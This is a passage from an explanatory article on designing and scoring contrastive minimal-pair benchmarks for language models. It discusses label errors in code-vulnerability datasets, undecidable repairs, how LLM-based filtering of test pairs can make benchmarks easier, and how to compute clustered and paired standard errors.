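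Elazar and colleagues discuss a similar case. In one Winograd sentence, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of steel", so "it" is the ball. A sentence in the WinoGrande training data compares the hardness of a steel property and a wooden one. A model could learn from this that steel is hard, which is the knowledge the Winograd sentence requires. Elazar and colleagues ask whether the model would also learn anything about styrofoam.

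The reply is convincing when the pattern is a fact that bears on the question. It doesn't apply to a model that relies on the order of identification numbers, or to a probe that mostly detects code added by repairs, because those patterns don't explain why a claim is false or why code is unsafe.

A tester can check whether a model is using a fact or just associating words by writing items in which the usual association gives the wrong answer. For example, a storm blows the roof off a shed and onto an apple tree, and the owner has to get "it" removed. Here "it" is the roof. A model that simply links "removed" with trees will get the original sentence right and this one wrong, while a model that uses the events described should get both right.

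In the ball and table example, the tester could replace steel with other materials, such as concrete or cardboard. The tester could also invent a material and state in the prompt that it is harder than steel. The model can't have learned any association with the invented name, so it would have to apply the stated hardness.

Ananya describes an experiment that made a similar change to a familiar rule. GPT-4 had to add numbers such as 27 and 62, first in base ten and then in base nine, where the answer is 100. It scored above chance in base nine but much lower than in base ten. This suggests that it could partly follow the new rule but depended heavily on familiar sums.

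Rewording is another useful check, because a model that understands a sentence should usually give the same answer when only the phrasing changes. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues reworded sentences that six language models had classified correctly. On datasets the models hadn't trained on, the models changed up to 58% of their answers. The researchers started only with correct answers, so any random variation would also appear as a loss of accuracy. Sending the original questions again, as Jiang and Zhai did, would help separate random variation from the effect of rewording.

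If a model fails when word associations point to the wrong answer, its correct pairs are poor evidence of understanding. If it succeeds on those items, on new materials and on rewordings, and its explanations identify the relevant facts, simple word association can't fully account for its answers. The model may still be recognising patterns, but those patterns would have to include how objects and events relate to each other, which is much of what understanding such sentences involves.

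## Wrong labels, unanswerable pairs and sampling error

Suppose 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, independently of one another. A perfect model then scores 95% on individual items. It gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of pairs. With groups of eight items, all eight labels must be right, and its score falls to about 66%.

Wrong labels are rarely independent. If 5% of labels are wrong and each is in a different pair, 10% of pairs contain an error and a perfect model scores 90%. If the wrong labels come from swapping the two labels in a pair, only 5% of pairs are affected and a perfect model scores 95%.

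In code security, a pair is more likely to have one wrong label than two. If the change between the two versions had nothing to do with security, both may be safe, even though the test labels the old one flawed. A model that correctly says both are safe then gets no credit for the pair, and its result looks the same as that of a model that habitually repeats its answer.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MONO*, used a language model to sort the code changes in MegaVul, a collection of repairs for publicly catalogued flaws. The model classified 31% as something other than security repairs, such as ordinary bug fixes. Experts checked 150 of those and agreed with the model on 131. In one case, a developer had changed 15 functions at once but only one of the changes fixed the flaw, so the other 14 functions had wrong labels.

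The experts also confirmed 107 wrongly included changes among 500 entries from PrimeVul. If the PrimeVul test pairs had the same error rate, a perfect model would score only about 79% on them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report much cleaner labels in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. They built 2,000 pairs, partly from PrimeVul, checked 50 of them by hand and found 98% of the labels accurate. The two groups may have applied different standards, and 50 pairs are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

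Wrong labels and ambiguous items may make a perfect score impossible for anyone. A more realistic target is the pair score of people who answer the same items under the same rule. Human item accuracy can't replace this score because it only sets limits on pair accuracy. People should see the two items in a pair well apart, since comparing them side by side is a different task.

People agreed with nearly all of NoCha's labels, but they do much worse on some tests. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) adapted 20 visual tests from a 1976 psychology collection. Most of the tests give credit only when every answer in a group is correct. University students averaged 78.8% under this rule, and GPT-5.5, the best of 39 models, scored 55.9%. But on a test about diagrams of how things are related, the students scored 51.7% and GPT-5.5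 scored 96.7%. Without the students' score, a model that scored 60% on that test would look weak even though it did better than they did.

### Repairs that the code doesn't explain

Some labels may be right but impossible to work out from the code. Gao and colleagues call a repair *undecidable* if the available code doesn't reveal what was wrong with the original. To estimate how common this is, they gave an AI agent each program's code and up to eight rounds to trace the cause of a known flaw. It failed on 1,106 of 5,573 flaws, or 19.8%. The researchers examined 100 of these failures and judged 84 undecidable, so they estimate that 84% of the 19.8%, or 16.7% of all cases, are undecidable. They attributed the other 16 failures to noise and the limitations of the tools.

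| Why the code doesn't settle the question | Repairs (of 84) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The problem depends on how the whole system runs | 28 | An uncaught error keeps a device from starting, though the code handles errors in a standard way |
| The program has an unwritten rule | 21 | Service accounts must not have placeholder email addresses |
| The repair may be an unnecessary precaution | 18 | A new check comes before a call that might be safe without it |
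| The reader needs outside knowledge | 9 | The repair depends on what one bit means to a particular device |
| The change isn't really a security repair | 8 | A developer empties a function while replacing an old interface |

The true share could be higher or lower. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a better agent might be able to trace some of the discarded flaws. The agent may also have accepted some undecidable repairs, since experts rejected its explanation in 8 of 50 cases that it had marked as solved with high confidence.

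If 16.7% of pairs are undecidable, a model that gets every other pair right and gives the same answer to both items in each undecidable pair would score 91.7% by item and 83.3% by pair. The best systems on PrimeVul got about 40% of pairs right without being told what the flaw was, so undecidable pairs at this rate would explain only a small part of their failures.

The rate may be much higher when a model sees only one function. Of the 4,467 flaws the agent traced, only 493 (11%) had their whole cause inside the repaired function. The other 89% may still be decidable from that function alone, because a reader can often spot a missing check without tracing everything that leads to it.

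Li and colleagues describe a function that stores a message's length in a variable too small for messages over 64 kilobytes. The repaired version uses a larger variable, but GPT-4o still flagged it, warning that a request for memory might fail and leave the program using an invalid address. This can't happen, because the code that handles the request shuts the program down if it fails, but someone who sees only this function could reasonably worry about it.

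### What surrounding code adds

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,128 pairs, with and without the surrounding code that their agent had collected. The extra code raised every model's pair accuracy by 1.5 to 7.2 points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, did best, at 47%.

DeepSeek-R1 must therefore have scored at least 39.8% without the extra code, three times GPT-4's result on PrimeVul. The prompts described the kinds of weakness to look for, which probably helped. The pairs also came from flaws that the agent could trace, so they may have been easier than average.

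Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 of their pairs, supplying about eight times as much surrounding code as function code. DeepSeek-R1 again did best, with both answers right in 37% of pairs, and it flagged both functions in only about 10%. Its item accuracy was 67%, which implies that it got both answers wrong in about 3% of pairs and cleared both functions in about half. It missed about half the flaws, and this was now a bigger problem than flagging repaired code.

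Besides the extra code, changes to the prompt and scoring could have contributed to this improvement. The prompt named the type of flaw and marked the relevant lines, and GPT-4o judged the models' explanations. If a model flagged a repaired function for a reason unrelated to the original flaw, it was told to ignore that reason and try again, up to four times. These retries turn some pairs with both functions flagged into correct pairs. But a model had to identify the right flaw in the flawed function to get credit, which makes the test harder. The 25% chance level that Li and colleagues use for comparison doesn't apply under these rules.

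The gain of 1.5 to 7.2 points is a better measure of what the extra code contributes, because Gao and colleagues compared the same pairs with and without it. But their agent chose which code to include after seeing the repair, which a tool searching for unknown flaws would not have.

Reasoning about the repair remains difficult even when the context is available. Li and colleagues examined 21 repaired functions that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, correctly cleared. DeepSeek-R1 missed the repair in only two. In the other 19, it identified the repair but wrongly judged it insufficient, and in six of those it had first reached the right conclusion and then reversed it.

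### Filtering pairs with a language model

Test designers could ask a language model to find bad pairs and delete those, which is much cheaper than paying people to check. But the model may also reject good pairs that are difficult for language models. Gao and colleagues' method carries this risk because it discards every flaw that its agent can't trace.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, compared the labels in grammar tests with human judgments. These tests give a model credit for a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one. They used 348 English pairs, each with judgments from about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with judgments from 12 native speakers. For 5.5% of the English pairs and 6.6% of the French ones, at most half the judges preferred the sentence labeled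 acceptable.

Three commercial models then checked the pairs. When they chose between the two English sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, while a single person caught 47%. When most labels are right, a checker can reach high agreement and still miss most of the wrong ones.

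Tang and Qu's main filter was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated each sentence separately. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, ten open models with up to 9 billion parameters scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter rejected than on those it accepted. In one French pair, 11 of 12 speakers preferred a sentence with *copinages* to one with the English loanword *plugs*. Six of the seven automatic checks rejected this pair, and only two of the ten open models preferred the sentence with *copinages*.

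Deleting all the pairs the filter rejected raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Tang and Qu repeated the experiment in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance. The models scored 13.4 points lower on the rejected pairs, and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did.

Part of this effect comes from pairs that are hard for both people and models. The models scored 13.7 points lower on pairs that a single human judge rejected. Human filtering also raises scores by removing wrong labels. In French, the models scored 3.4 points higher after automatic filtering than after human filtering, but in English and Dutch the two kinds of filtering gave almost the same average. The ranking of the ten models barely changed under any filter.

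The evidence that automatic filtering makes a test too easy is therefore strongest for French. Tang and Qu didn't test larger models, and a similar experiment on code would need human judgments of each pair. They recommend sending rejected pairs to people instead of deleting them. This keeps the filter from removing difficult pairs, but it won't catch wrong labels that the model accepts.

### Sampling error in a test of 500 pairs

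Even a test with perfect labels contains only a sample of the possible pairs. Suppose a model gets both items right in 330 of 500 pairs, exactly one right in 140 and neither right in 30. Its pair accuracy is 66% and its item accuracy is 80%.

The *standard error* measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew new samples of the same size. For pair accuracy, it is:

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 500) = 2.1 percentage points

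The tester drew 500 pairs, and the two items in a pair share most of their text, so the result on one helps predict the result on the other. Using the same formula for item accuracy with 1,000 items gives 1.26 points, but this treats the items as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends *clustered* standard errors for questions that come in groups.

For pairs, this means giving each pair a single score of 1, 0.5 or 0, according to the share of its items that are right. The average is 0.8, and the variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

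0.66 × 1² + 0.28 × 0.5² + 0.06 × 0² − 0.8² = 0.09

The standard error of item accuracy is √(0.09 / 500), or 1.34 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, which gives 77.4% to 82.6% for item accuracy and 61.8% to 70.2% for pair accuracy.

Clustering makes little difference here, but in one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. With contrastive pairs, clustering can instead reduce the standard error. Claude Opus 4.8 got exactly one function right in most of its 1,000 code pairs, so its score varies little from pair to pair. The standard error of its item accuracy is 1.10 points with the ordinary formula and 0.65 with the clustered one.

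Pairs can also belong to larger groups, such as several pairs about one novel or from one software project. If results within a group are related, the tester should treat each novel or project, rather than each pair, as the unit when estimating sampling error. Running a model several times on the same pairs reduces the effect of variation between runs, but it doesn't add pairs to the sample.

A larger sample, even one of 50,000 pairs, doesn't reduce the error from wrong labels either. If 5% of the labels in this example were wrong independently, the model's measured item accuracy would be about 77% instead of 80%, and its pair accuracy about 61% instead of 66%. Both differences are more than twice the standard error.

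### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose a second model gets 305 of the same 500 pairs right, or 61%. The two models are both right on 270 pairs, only the first is right on 60, and only the second is right on 35. Neither is right on the other 135.

The difference is 5 points. If each model had taken a separate test of 500 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 3.0 points, and the 95% interval would run from −1 to 11. But because they answered the same pairs, we can calculate the difference pair by pair. Each pair counts as +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is then:

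√[(95/500 − 0.05²) / 500] = 1.9 points

The interval now runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the first model is probably better. *McNemar's test* uses the same information to calculate how often a split at least as uneven as 60 to 35 would occur if each of the 95 disagreements were equally likely to favour either model. Here, that is about once in a hundred tests. To compare item accuracy instead, the tester would subtract one model's score on each pair (1, 0.5 or 0) from the other's.

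Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates how large a test must be to detect a given difference reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is:

7.85 × (share of pairs on which exactly one model is right − *d*²) / *d*²

With the figures above, the test needs 589 pairs to detect even a 5-point difference. If the models disagreed just as often but differed by only 2 points, it would need about 3,700.

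Many published rankings don't meet this standard. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the size of the test. Adjusting for questions from the same subject raised the number to six. Most paired tests are far smaller, which is one reason to be cautious about close positions in Cichoń and Dmitruk's ranking.

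### When a group of eight is too large

Huang and colleagues' test includes 20 groups of eight questions about rotated cards, and a model gets credit for a group only if all eight answers are right. This reduces the chance level from 50% to 0.39%, but it discards a lot of information. GPT-5.2 answered 98 of the 160 questions correctly and Llama 3.2 90B answered 68, yet both scored zero when graded by group.

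Huang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the eight questions measure one ability. GPT-5.5 got 88.1% of the questions right. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten all eight questions right in about 36% of the groups (0.881⁸), but it did so in 50%. They also point out that the models with the best group scores also get the most individual questions right, so weaker models score zero because their answers are close to guesses.

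The comparison with independence is weak evidence because 50% is only 10 of 20 groups, and a model with independent errors and the same accuracy would complete at least 10 groups about 15% of the time. Even a reliable excess wouldn't show that the questions measure one ability, since it could also arise if some cards were harder than others. The second point is a good reason to trust the broad ranking, but it also means item scores would have given much the same ranking without the zeros.

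All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when a partly correct answer is useless. Huang and colleagues also turn each five-option question into five yes/no questions, one per option. A model that accepts the right option and two wrong ones hasn't answered the original question, so it should get no credit. The eight card questions are different, because each has its own answer, and seven right out of eight is much better than none. A tester could report how many groups had eight correct answers, how many had seven, and so on. Pairing a card that has only been rotated with one that has also been turned over would be enough to catch a model that always gives the same answer.

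A group score of zero can also have several causes. In another part of the test, some groups contain a statement, its negation and two versions with the pictures swapped. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored zero on all three tests of this kind, and a separate analysis found that it always gave a statement and its negation the same answer. The group score alone couldn't show whether the model was doing this, guessing at random or making a single error in every group.

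### What to report

Published results from a paired test should include:

- **Item accuracy and pair accuracy**, calculated from the same answers. If people took the test, their scores should follow the same two rules.
- **The number of pairs with each of the four outcomes**, if the test uses yes/no contrastive pairs. For other pairs, the report should give the numbers with two, one and no right answers, and say which side was right when only one was.
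- **The chance level and the kind of guessing it assumes.**
- **The presentation.** Readers need to know whether the model saw one item or both, in what order, what the prompt said about the answers, and how much surrounding material it included.
- **Answers that the scoring program couldn't read**, and whether they counted as errors. One small model in Li and colleagues' study produced unusable output in 32% of pairs, and its failures tended to come with longer prompts. If 10% of answers are unreadable at random and count as errors, a model that is otherwise perfect scores 90% by item and 81% by pair.
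- **The number of pairs and a 95% interval for each score**, with whole pairs (or whole books or projects) as the unit. For a comparison of two models, the interval should be for their difference on the same pairs.
- **How the designers checked the labels and which pairs they removed.** If a language model did the filtering, they should also give scores on the pairs it rejected but people accepted.
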